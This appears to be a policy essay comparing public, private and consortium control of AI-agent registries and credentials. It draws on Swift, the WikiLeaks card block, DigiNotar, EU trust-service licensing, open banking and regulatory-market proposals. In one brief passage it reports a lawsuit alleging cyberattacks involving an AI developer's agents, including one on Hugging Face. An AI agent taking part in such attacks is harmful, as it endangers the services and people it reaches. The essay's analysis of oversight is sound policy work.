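Some operators of the servers that look up website names temporarily stopped checking .de signatures to get around the failure. That was reasonable for three hours, but it would be dangerous for suppliers to accept AI agents unchecked whenever the registry failed, because attackers would then have a good reason to make it fail. Suppliers could instead accept small orders during an outage and hold large ones until they could check the agents that placed them.

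These failures are too few and too different to show which kind of owner is safest. In each case, the damage was large because so many services relied on the same component.

### Who can order a change of cryptography?

A digital signature depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and impractically hard to reverse. Anyone who could reverse it could forge every credential based on it, regardless of the issuer. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its researchers and OpenAI's, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The US government's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers,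 do not share the weaknesses.

If agents' credentials used a weakened algorithm, their issuers could add a second signature based on a safer one, and suppliers would update their software to check both. But an attacker could keep using forged credentials with only the old signature until the bakery's suppliers stopped accepting them. Somebody therefore has to set a date for suppliers to do so, and any agent without the second signature by then will stop working.

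The US government can set deadlines for moving its own systems to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order has also brought the deadline for federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030. Private companies have no such deadline. On 2 December, the National Security Agency and two other government bodies asked industry to move quickly, and eight large companies supported the request the same day. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) sets no shared deadline for the eight. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Google aims for 2029.

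Six of the eight companies also sit on the board of the Agentic AI Foundation, the consortium that maintains the main protocols for agents. The foundation could add new algorithms to those protocols, but it could not make a shop reject the old ones. Cloudflare probably could for the sites it protects, much as browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates. Cloudflare could act faster than a legislature, but small operators might lose access before they could afford the change.

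The replacement standards may eventually need replacing too. Otto reports that earlier in the same week Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them. The company said the research does not break the standards in practice, but that it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Whoever runs an agent registry should therefore be able to change its algorithms more than once, and should rehearse doing so.

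### Who can demand an operator's records

A registry records who trades with whom. A ministry running it could use that record to look for tax evasion, a company could use it to sell products, and members of a consortium could use it to study one another's customers. Outsiders therefore need a way to check how the operator uses the record.

If a ministry runs the registry, a parliamentary committee, a public auditor or a court can usually demand records. Many countries also let citizens request documents, though governments can often refuse on grounds of national security. A company has to answer to regulators only where a law gives them the power to ask, and otherwise it mostly chooses what to publish. Cloudflare's account of its outage, for example, was unusually detailed but self-reported.

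A consortium's members can question its managers through the board. This oversight is good at checking waste, but it is weaker when all the members would prefer to keep something quiet. Public supervisors can help, although their remit may be too narrow, as it was at Swift.

### How American investigators got Swift's messages

Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is one of the closest existing parallels to a worldwide consortium for agents. It is a Belgian cooperative that financial institutions own and use to send one another payment instructions. It carries the messages but does not move the money. *Sanctions against Russia* (Gex and Vives, 2022) reports that Swift had more than 11,000 users in 200 countries and carried 10.6 billion messages in 2021.

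After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering Swift to hand over messages for terrorism investigations. *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), by the Article 29 Working Party of EU privacy regulators, counted 64 such orders. Swift kept copies of all its messages, including the names of payers and payees, for 124 days at two centres, one in Europe and one in the United States. At the volume Swift handled in 2005, each centre would have held about 850 million messages at a time. The American centre had to obey American orders, even for a payment between two European countries.

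Swift negotiated some limits. It sent large sets of messages to a "black box" that the Treasury owned, and the Treasury then ran narrower searches within it. But neither Swift nor the European banks told their customers, and the regulators said Swift's own controls could not replace independent scrutiny.

The European Data Protection Supervisor found in 2007 that Swift had told the central banks overseeing it about the transfers in 2002. The central banks decided the matter was outside their role, which was to protect financial stability. Many of them, including the European Central Bank, also believed that secrecy rules prevented them from telling the privacy authorities. They had no power to fine Swift and relied mainly on persuasion. The public learned of the transfers from newspapers in June 2006.

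Belgium's privacy commission then found that Swift had broken European privacy rules. The prime minister said the government would not go to court to stop the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. After a longer review, the commission concluded in December 2008 that Swift had been obliged to obey lawful American orders and had complied with Belgian law. Swift (2008) published a summary of the decision.

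Swift's most effective response was to change where it kept the data. Since early 2010 it has stored messages sent within Europe only at its European centres, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. An agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since August 2010, still lets the US Treasury request some data from Europe under published rules. The United States also continues to issue orders to Swift's US centre.

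An agent registry with a backup in another country would give that country's government the same opportunity. The operator could reduce the risk by deleting records sooner. If Swift had kept messages for seven days instead of 124, an order could have reached about 94% fewer of them at any one time, though banks would have had less evidence for settling disputes. The registry's overseers should also include someone responsible for protecting privacy who is free to report problems to the authorities.

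### How a bank loses its place on Swift

States have also used Swift to cut off banks. Gex and Vives explain that this means deleting the bank's identification code from Swift's register, which stops the bank from sending or receiving messages. An agent registry could exclude a principal in the same way.

Swift has refused to make sanctions decisions itself. When campaigners demanded that it disconnect Israel and Russia, Swift (2014) replied that it had "no authority to make sanctions decisions" and would not give in to political pressure. But it has to obey EU law, and it had already disconnected Iranian banks under an EU regulation in 2012. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU adopted another regulation on 1 March 2022, and Swift disconnected seven Russian entities on 12 March (Swift, 2022). It disconnected three Belarusian banks on 20 March.

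Joint ownership thus protected banks from arbitrary exclusion by Swift's managers, but not from the government of the place where Swift is based. The EU at least published its decisions, and the banks could challenge them in court, though a challenge can take years. The EU imposed sanctions on Iran's Bank Mellat in July 2010. The bank won its case in January 2013, but the EU's appeal lasted until February 2016.

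If one country hosted the world's main agent registry, it could exclude another country's businesses from much of online trade. Some governments would probably build their own registries for this reason, even if a shared one worked better.

### The card networks and WikiLeaks

In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, without any legal order to do so. They and PayPal all cut it off within about ten days of its starting to release confidential American diplomatic cables. American politicians had condemned WikiLeaks and urged companies to stop serving it, but no court had found that it had broken the law, and it had no hearing before the networks cut it off. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it did not have enough evidence to place WikiLeaks under sanctions, but the block continued. WikiLeaks said it had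 lost 95% of its revenue.

DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected the donations, failed to persuade the European Commission to intervene under competition law, but it won a contract claim against Valitor, the card networks' partner in Iceland. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Valitor had broken its contract and must process the donations. In 2019, more than eight years after the block began, a lower court awarded about 1.2 billion krónur (roughly $10 million) in damages. Donors who had wanted to use their cards had no comparable claim.

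Companies need to stop fraud quickly, and a full hearing before every suspension would help criminals. But there was time to hear WikiLeaks after the suspension, and an independent body could have asked the networks which rule WikiLeaks had broken. The case also suggests that a government can sometimes get a private operator to do what the government lacks the legal grounds to order. An agent registry should therefore publish the requests it receives from officials, including informal ones.

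### If a registry removes the bakery's agent by mistake

Suppose a registry confuses the bakery with a similarly named company whose agent has been sending false orders. The registry removes the bakery's agent in early December, and suppliers refuse the agent's orders for three weeks. The bakery pays staff 1,500 euros to order by hand and loses 9,000 euros of Christmas trade, so the mistake costs it 10,500 euros.

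A registry's mistakes would matter more if the law made registration compulsory, because a business could not simply switch to another provider. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry that ties each agent to an identified person or organisation, and they discuss registration as a condition of taking part in the economy. They list the registry's governance as an open question.

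If a ministry withdrew the registration of a bakery's agent, in most European countries it would have to give reasons, and the bakery could appeal to an administrative court. In an urgent case, the court might restore the registration before it ruled on the rest of the appeal.

The bakery would find it harder to recover its 10,500 euros from a state-run registry. People can't sue a state without its consent, a principle called state immunity. The United States has consented to many claims for negligence, but not to most claims for misrepresentation or interference with contracts. A claim against a registry that wrongly told suppliers not to trust an agent could easily fall within those exceptions. EU countries must compensate people for sufficiently serious breaches of EU law, and national laws cover some other mistakes. If the registry belonged to a foreign state, courts in the bakery's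 country would probably refuse to judge how that state used its public powers.

A victim may also have to prove each loss. In 2014 an EU court awarded 50,000 euros to Safa Nicu, an Iranian company that the EU had wrongly sanctioned, for damage to its reputation. The company received nothing for lost business because it had not proved that the sanctions caused the loss.

Even correcting a mistake can take years. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford University, on the US no-fly list. She sued in 2006. The government resisted disclosure on national security grounds, and a judge did not order it to correct its records until January 2014.

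A bakery owner harmed by a public registry's mistake could complain to an ombudsman or a member of parliament. This works best when the same mistake has harmed many people, and one bakery will seldom change a minister's priorities. Sajjanhar (2026), in *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure*, argues that giving every citizen an agent on public systems would not give them power over the systems that interpret and act for them. A public registry would therefore need its own appeals office.

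Estonia has the best opportunity to plan for who will be responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake. The prime minister did not explain this when he backed the country's agent codes in June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*. The rules will also need to cover mistakes by the state.

A company that cut off an agent by mistake could restore it within an hour if it recognised the mistake. It also has a commercial reason to look after its customers, though this may not be strong when only one small customer complains. The company will probably notice sooner if the mistake affects many customers at once. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the internet routes of some of its customers.

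The bakery's legal rights would depend mainly on its contract. Online services often reserve the right to suspend a customer and limit damages to the fees paid over the previous year. If the bakery paid 60 euros a year, it could recover at most 60 euros of its 10,500-euro loss. Many European courts would refuse to apply such a limit to deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, but confusing two similar names might not count as either. If the agent's developer had registered the agent on the bakery's behalf, the bakery might have no contract with the registry.

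Competition law could help if the company were dominant, but a case would probably take years and cost far more than the bakery lost. Otherwise, the bakery could move to another registry, if its suppliers accepted one, or ask politicians for a new law.

A government can sometimes act against a company on behalf of people who have no contract with it. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. A government is less likely to bring such a case against one of its own ministries.

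The bakery probably would not be a member of a consortium that ran the infrastructure, so it could not vote or use the members' complaints procedure. A small business would have to persuade its bank or trade association to speak for it. Even members may have unequal power. Gex and Vives say Swift's users get board seats in proportion to how much they use it.

When competitors jointly exclude someone, competition law may provide a remedy. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange, which its member brokers then controlled, ordered them to cut their private wires to Harold Silver's securities firms in Texas. It gave Silver no notice, reasons or hearing. In 1963 the US Supreme Court held that this broke competition law, partly because a hearing might have exposed a mistake.

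The court's 1985 ruling is less helpful to the bakery. A purchasing cooperative of stationery shops in the north-western United States had expelled a member without a hearing, and the court held that this was not automatically illegal, since the cooperative might not have had enough market power to do serious harm. The bakery would therefore have a stronger case against a consortium that nearly all suppliers relied on. Even if the bakery won, it could have trouble collecting damages, because a consortium may be a separate company with few assets of its own.

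Under any of the three forms of control, the bakery would benefit most from a quick correction. The registry could suspend an agent before removing it, give reasons at once and have a person review any objection within two days. It would then have to notify every supplier that had downloaded the mistaken entry. A fixed payment of, say, 200 euros a day would give the bakery 4,200 euros for three weeks without requiring it to prove which sales it had lost. The payment would also give the registry a reason to correct mistakes quickly.

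### The three forms compared

Most entries below rest on a single case, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

| Form of control | Security | Oversight | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Estonia could stop every flawed card at once, but one chip had put 800,000 cards at risk | Britain's National Audit Office could examine GOV.UK Verify and publish its poor results | Ibrahim got a court to correct the no-fly list, but only after more than nine years |
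| Private | Cloudflare fixed its main fault in about three hours, but one file had disrupted services worldwide | OpenAI decided what outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could examine | WikiLeaks had no hearing; DataCell won in court because it had a contract |
| Consortium | DENIC's outage also lasted about three hours, despite an outside audit | Central banks knew of American access to Swift's data from 2002 but did not tell privacy authorities | Silver, who was not a member of the stock exchange, won under competition law after it cut him off without a hearing |

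## Public rules with private operators

Few of these arrangements were purely public or private. Estonia's government relied on a company's chips for its identity cards, and Swift's owners had to obey EU law. A government that worries about how companies run agent infrastructure therefore doesn't have to run it itself. Chan lists three options: convene companies to develop standards, regulate them, or establish institutions that provide the infrastructure. Regulation can mean a compulsory standard or a licence to operate, and a public institution can compete with companies or replace them, so there are five options in total.

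| Step | Who writes the rules | Who builds and operates | Who pays | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Companies, with government advice | Companies | Customers; taxpayers fund the meetings | Nobody new |
| Compulsory standard | Industry or government; the law makes the rules binding | Companies | Customers | A regulator |
| Licensed operators | Government | Companies with a licence | Customers | A regulator that can withdraw the licence |
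| Public competitor | Government, at least for its own service | Government and companies, side by side | Each service's users | Preferably a body separate from the public operator |
| Full public operation | Government | Government | Taxpayers or users | Auditors, courts and parliament |

### The American standards initiative

The United States has started with convening. On 17 February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if people can't rely on agents or agents can't work together. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three strands:

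- **Industry standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also tries to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that keep protocols from working together. The National Science Foundation, which once paid for the internet's American backbone, funds the development and security of open-source projects.
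- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that protocol designers can use and that let consumers compare products.

The tests could be especially useful because competition does little to improve security that buyers can't see. But the initiative also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance", which may make other governments reluctant to adopt its guidelines.

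NIST's identity project belongs to its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from products already on the market. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose to apply existing standards to agents and publish a guide to what they build. They ask, for example, how to revoke an agent's keys, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and might cover outside agents from untrusted sources later. A large company could use the guide to control its staff's agents, but the guide would not cover how the box supplier should treat an order from a stranger's agent.

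*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's summary of a conference talk, reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses and says the demonstration project is planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", although the centre has released a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", as *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains.

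NIST has published more general material since the launch. It had asked the public about agent security, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts over 80 substantive replies. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents wanted government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

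In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that people were giving agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell who did what. Organisations can already use existing standards to give their agents short-lived, narrow permissions. Consumer agents are harder to manage, because a shop has little control over a visiting agent's identity and may mistake it for a person. Standards bodies have only begun to work on this problem.

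In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting the tokens that give people and software access to online services. A second article on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed in October. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work. On 9 November, NIST (2026) issued a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

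After nine months, the initiative has produced guidance, summaries and drafts, but no new standard for identifying an agent to a stranger. That pace is normal for standards work, but companies are releasing agents much faster. The work also depends on a few specialists. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the NIST centre that launched the initiative.

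Voluntary guidelines can gain force without a new law. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative may influence what government buyers require, how companies vet their suppliers and what regulators expect of the firms they supervise. If a large ministry bought only agents that met a NIST guideline, developers might find it cheaper to meet the guideline for every customer.

### From a voluntary charger to a compulsory one

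When the European Union sought a common phone charger, a voluntary agreement achieved most of the benefit, but it took a law to bring in the last large company, Apple. In 2009 the European Commission persuaded the main phone makers to sign the agreement. The number of charger types fell from about 30 to three, but Apple kept its own connector and offered an adapter. In 2022 the EU passed a law that required new phones to use the USB-C connector from the end of 2024.

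A compulsory standard can also preserve a bad or outdated design. The charger law lets the Commission update the technical requirements, but agent protocols change much faster than plugs. A law would be safer if it specified a result, for example that every supplier must learn of a revoked credential within an hour, and let companies choose the protocol. Requiring a standard also does more to get companies to adopt it than to make them use it honestly. American telephone companies signed many more calls once they had to, but some kept giving high ratings to bad calls.

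### Does the Digital Markets Act reach agents?

A law can also require a company to open its system to competitors. The EU's Digital Markets Act does this for "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses can't easily avoid. The Act lists ten types of service. A company normally qualifies as a gatekeeper if one of its services of these types has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company has annual EU revenue of at least 7.5 billion euros or a market value of at least 75 billion.

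The list includes "virtual assistants" but does not name AI agents. The Act defines virtual assistants as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. An agent that orders cake boxes seems to fit this definition. However, the duties apply only after the Commission designates a particular service, and its first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistant.

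A company designated as a gatekeeper must let users take their data elsewhere, continuously and in real time, including data generated by their use of the service. Designation could therefore give the bakery a legal claim to much of what its agent had recorded, which OpenAI, Microsoft and others do not promise in their open letter.

The Act already affects agents indirectly through phones. Android is a designated operating system, so Google must let competitors use the same Android features that its own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how this duty applies to AI services that compete with Google's Gemini.

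Amazon's marketplace is also designated, but the Act contains no explicit duty for a marketplace to let an outside agent log in and buy. Perplexity would therefore have difficulty using the Act to get its Comet browser into Amazon's European stores. The Act also does not cover agent registries, because they are not a listed type of service. Even if they were listed, a registry with 200,000 business customers could be indispensable to suppliers and still fall far below the threshold of 45 million users.

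### Private signatures with legal force

Under licensing, the state decides which companies may do a job and can later withdraw permission. The EU has used this system for electronic signatures since 2016. Any company may sell them, but a "qualified" signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU, and only a qualified trust service provider can issue the certificate behind it. A company gets this status as follows:

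1. It pays an accredited auditor to inspect its security, staff and procedures.
2. It sends the audit report to the national supervisor, which normally decides within three months.
3. If the supervisor approves, it adds the company to a public list that software anywhere in the EU can check.
4. The company must pass another audit at least every two years. The supervisor can also inspect it at any time and remove its qualified status.

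The provider must have enough money or insurance to pay for damage. It must also have a plan for closing down, which an expiring agent registry would also need. The law helps victims by presuming that a qualified provider was negligent if its mistake causes a loss, unless the provider proves otherwise, whereas victims of an ordinary provider have to prove negligence themselves.

Only a person can make a qualified signature, so the bakery's agent could not make one. But the owner could sign the mandate, and the bakery could use an electronic seal, the equivalent for organisations, which software can apply automatically. A 2024 revision of the law also created qualified statements about a person's or company's attributes, which can include the power to represent a company. Extending these statements to AI agents would be a smaller change than creating a new official identity for each agent.

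State supervision did not prevent DigiNotar's failure. The company issued qualified certificates under an earlier law and was registered with the Dutch telecommunications regulator, which ended the registration about two weeks after the false Google certificate became public, by which time the browser makers had already acted. When the EU later proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, hundreds of security researchers objected that browser makers might be unable to remove a dangerous issuer quickly. The final law lets browser makers take precautions when they have substantiated security concerns, provided they notify the authorities. A licensing law for agent credentials should give suppliers the same freedom, because a licence shows only that an issuer passed its last inspection.

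### Permission to use someone else's bank

Open banking combines licensing with compulsory access. Under an EU directive that took effect in 2018, a bank must let a licensed company start payments from a customer's account if the customer agrees, and it can't require a contract with the company first. The company needs at least 50,000 euros of capital, plus insurance or a similar guarantee. It identifies itself to the bank with a certificate from a qualified trust service provider, and the customer approves the payment using the bank's own security checks.

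The bank may refuse access if it has objective evidence of fraud or unauthorised use, but it must report the refusal to its regulator. This is close to the rule suggested earlier for large marketplaces. If an unauthorised payment goes through, the bank refunds the customer, who doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the licensed company made the mistake. The bank can recover the money from the licensed company if that company was at fault.

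An agent's developer could hold such a licence or work with a company that has one. Standing permission is the harder problem, because European rules normally require the customer to approve each payment. Britain has a more suitable method, variable recurring payments, in which the customer sets a maximum for each payment and a total for the month. Its largest banks have had to offer this method for transfers between a customer's own accounts, but using it to pay shops depends on commercial agreements.

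Britain also required its nine largest banks to pay for a common technical standard. The EU left the design of the connections to banks and industry groups, and licensed companies complained that many of the connections worked poorly. A right of access is of little use if each bank or marketplace can provide its own unreliable connection.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments may lack the staff to inspect every issuer and developer. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators to achieve results the government sets, such as a maximum rate of false credentials. Every registry would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would write the detailed rules and compete on cost and method, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed.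 A private regulator could pay specialists more than a ministry can, and could work in several countries.

A registry might hire whichever regulator is least strict. A similar problem arose with medical devices in Europe, where manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that approve their products. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, repeatedly inspected the French company PIP, with advance notice, and did not discover that PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French public inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

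Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on the government to police the regulators. How closely the government must watch them depends on what they stand to lose. Suppose a lenient regulator earns an extra 300,000 euros a year from the clients it attracts, and its licence is worth 5 million. Leniency is profitable unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 6%. The government would still need enough expertise to catch lenient regulators fairly often, although it could examine a few regulators more easily than hundreds of registries.

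Changing who hires the inspector can also help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed by itself. It still suggests that Hadfield and Clark's proposal could be improved at low cost by letting private regulators compete for licences but not for clients, although this would weaken the price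 competition they want.

### A public service alongside private ones

A public competitor gives customers an alternative, as FedNow did for small American banks. The government doesn't need to forbid or license anything, and private operators can keep improving their services.

A public service can be useful even if few customers use it, because it can push private prices down. Suppose a private registry's costs are 2 cents a query and it charges 10. If a public registry of similar quality charges 3 cents, the private one will probably have to cut its price even if most suppliers never switch. The benefit depends on being able to switch, so suppliers would have to accept credentials from both registries.

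The public service can also compete unfairly. A ministry could use taxes to undercut a better private registry until the registry closed. American law limits this risk by requiring the Federal Reserve to recover the long-run cost of its payment services, including an allowance for the taxes and profit that a private company would have to cover. A public agent registry could follow the same rule, with an explicit subsidy for principals who couldn't afford the fee.

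### What a contract can't specify

The theoretical case for full public operation is stronger than the poor record of some government computer projects might suggest. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny make this case in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their main example. A government that hires a company to run a prison can't write every aspect of quality into the contract. For instance, it can specify the number of guards more easily than how good their judgment must be in a fight.

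In their model, the operator can look for ways to cut costs, some of which harm quality, and for ways to improve quality. A private contractor may make any cut the contract doesn't forbid and keeps the whole saving, so it cuts too much. To profit from a better service, it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, so it receives only part of the benefit and innovates too little. A public manager needs approval for either kind of change and can be replaced once the government knows the idea, so the manager gets an even smaller share. Public managers therefore do less harm by cutting costs but usually innovate even less than contractors.

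The contract for an agent registry could specify how fast the registry answers queries and how often it may be offline. It would be much harder to specify how sceptically staff should examine a new business's documents. Suppose the operator could save 2 million euros a year by making these checks less thorough, which would cost suppliers 3 million in extra fraud. Suppose it could also spend 1.5 million on a method of detecting hijacked agents that would save suppliers 4 million.

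A private operator would weaken the checks, because it would keep the 2 million saved and bear none of the losses from fraud. It would also develop the new method if it could negotiate for half of the benefit, since it would receive 2 million for spending 1.5 million. Together, the two decisions would leave society 1.5 million better off. A public manager who gained nothing from the saving and expected little reward for the new method would do neither, so private operation is better in this case. If weaker checks caused 6 million of fraud instead of 3 million, private operation would leave society 1.5 million worse off than public operation.

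Competition can improve quality, but only if the people harmed by poor quality choose the operator. The bakery chooses its registry, while its suppliers suffer much of the harm from careless checks, so competition for the bakery's business could make the checks worse. A non-profit operator might have less reason to cut checks because it can't distribute the savings to owners, though it could still cut them if it ran short of money.

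The parts of a registry also have different needs. The master list of which issuer may vouch for whom changes rarely and needs little innovation, but one false entry could expose thousands of principals, so it is a good candidate for public operation. Detecting hijacked agents requires constant innovation because attackers keep changing their methods, so companies should probably do it.

### When to move up a step

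Chan does not say what evidence would justify stronger intervention, but he suggests who could collect it. Consumer protection agencies could test new agents and their infrastructure for user control, neutrality and interoperability. Cybersecurity agencies could help organisations find weaknesses, and other public bodies could track how many businesses use agents and where critical infrastructure depends on them.

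Such tests could replace some of the guesswork about secret favouritism. An agency could send 1,000 identical requests through each of two developers' agents. If a gatekeeper blocked 4% of one developer's requests and 12% of the other's, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The gatekeeper might still have a good security reason, and should be allowed to explain it. If it had none and the difference persisted after the companies had agreed on a voluntary standard, there would be a good case for making equal treatment compulsory.

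Fake applications from invented businesses could test issuers in the same way. An issuer that rejected all 300 would probably accept fewer than 1% of similar applications. If many issuers accepted a tenth of the fake applications, and the industry's own body removed none of those issuers, the government should require issuers to hold a licence. The tests would also measure part of an issuer's quality, so a contract or licence could set a maximum error rate, which would weaken the argument for public operation.

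The case for a public competitor would be more convincing if a registry raised its fees well above its costs after competitors had left, or if lawful businesses couldn't find any registry that would accept them. A large market share is not enough, because a registry may have won its customers by being better. Full public operation would make sense if licensed companies repeatedly caused serious harm that inspections had failed to prevent, or if no company would provide an essential service on acceptable terms. Pooled monitoring for systemic risk could be such a service, since few customers will pay for it.

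How much evidence a government needs should also depend on how hard the system will be to change. Flawed identifiers are harder to replace than spending caps, so a government could reasonably require a working way to revoke them before the first major fraud. NIST's project would not provide one for consumer agents, because it starts with agents inside organisations.
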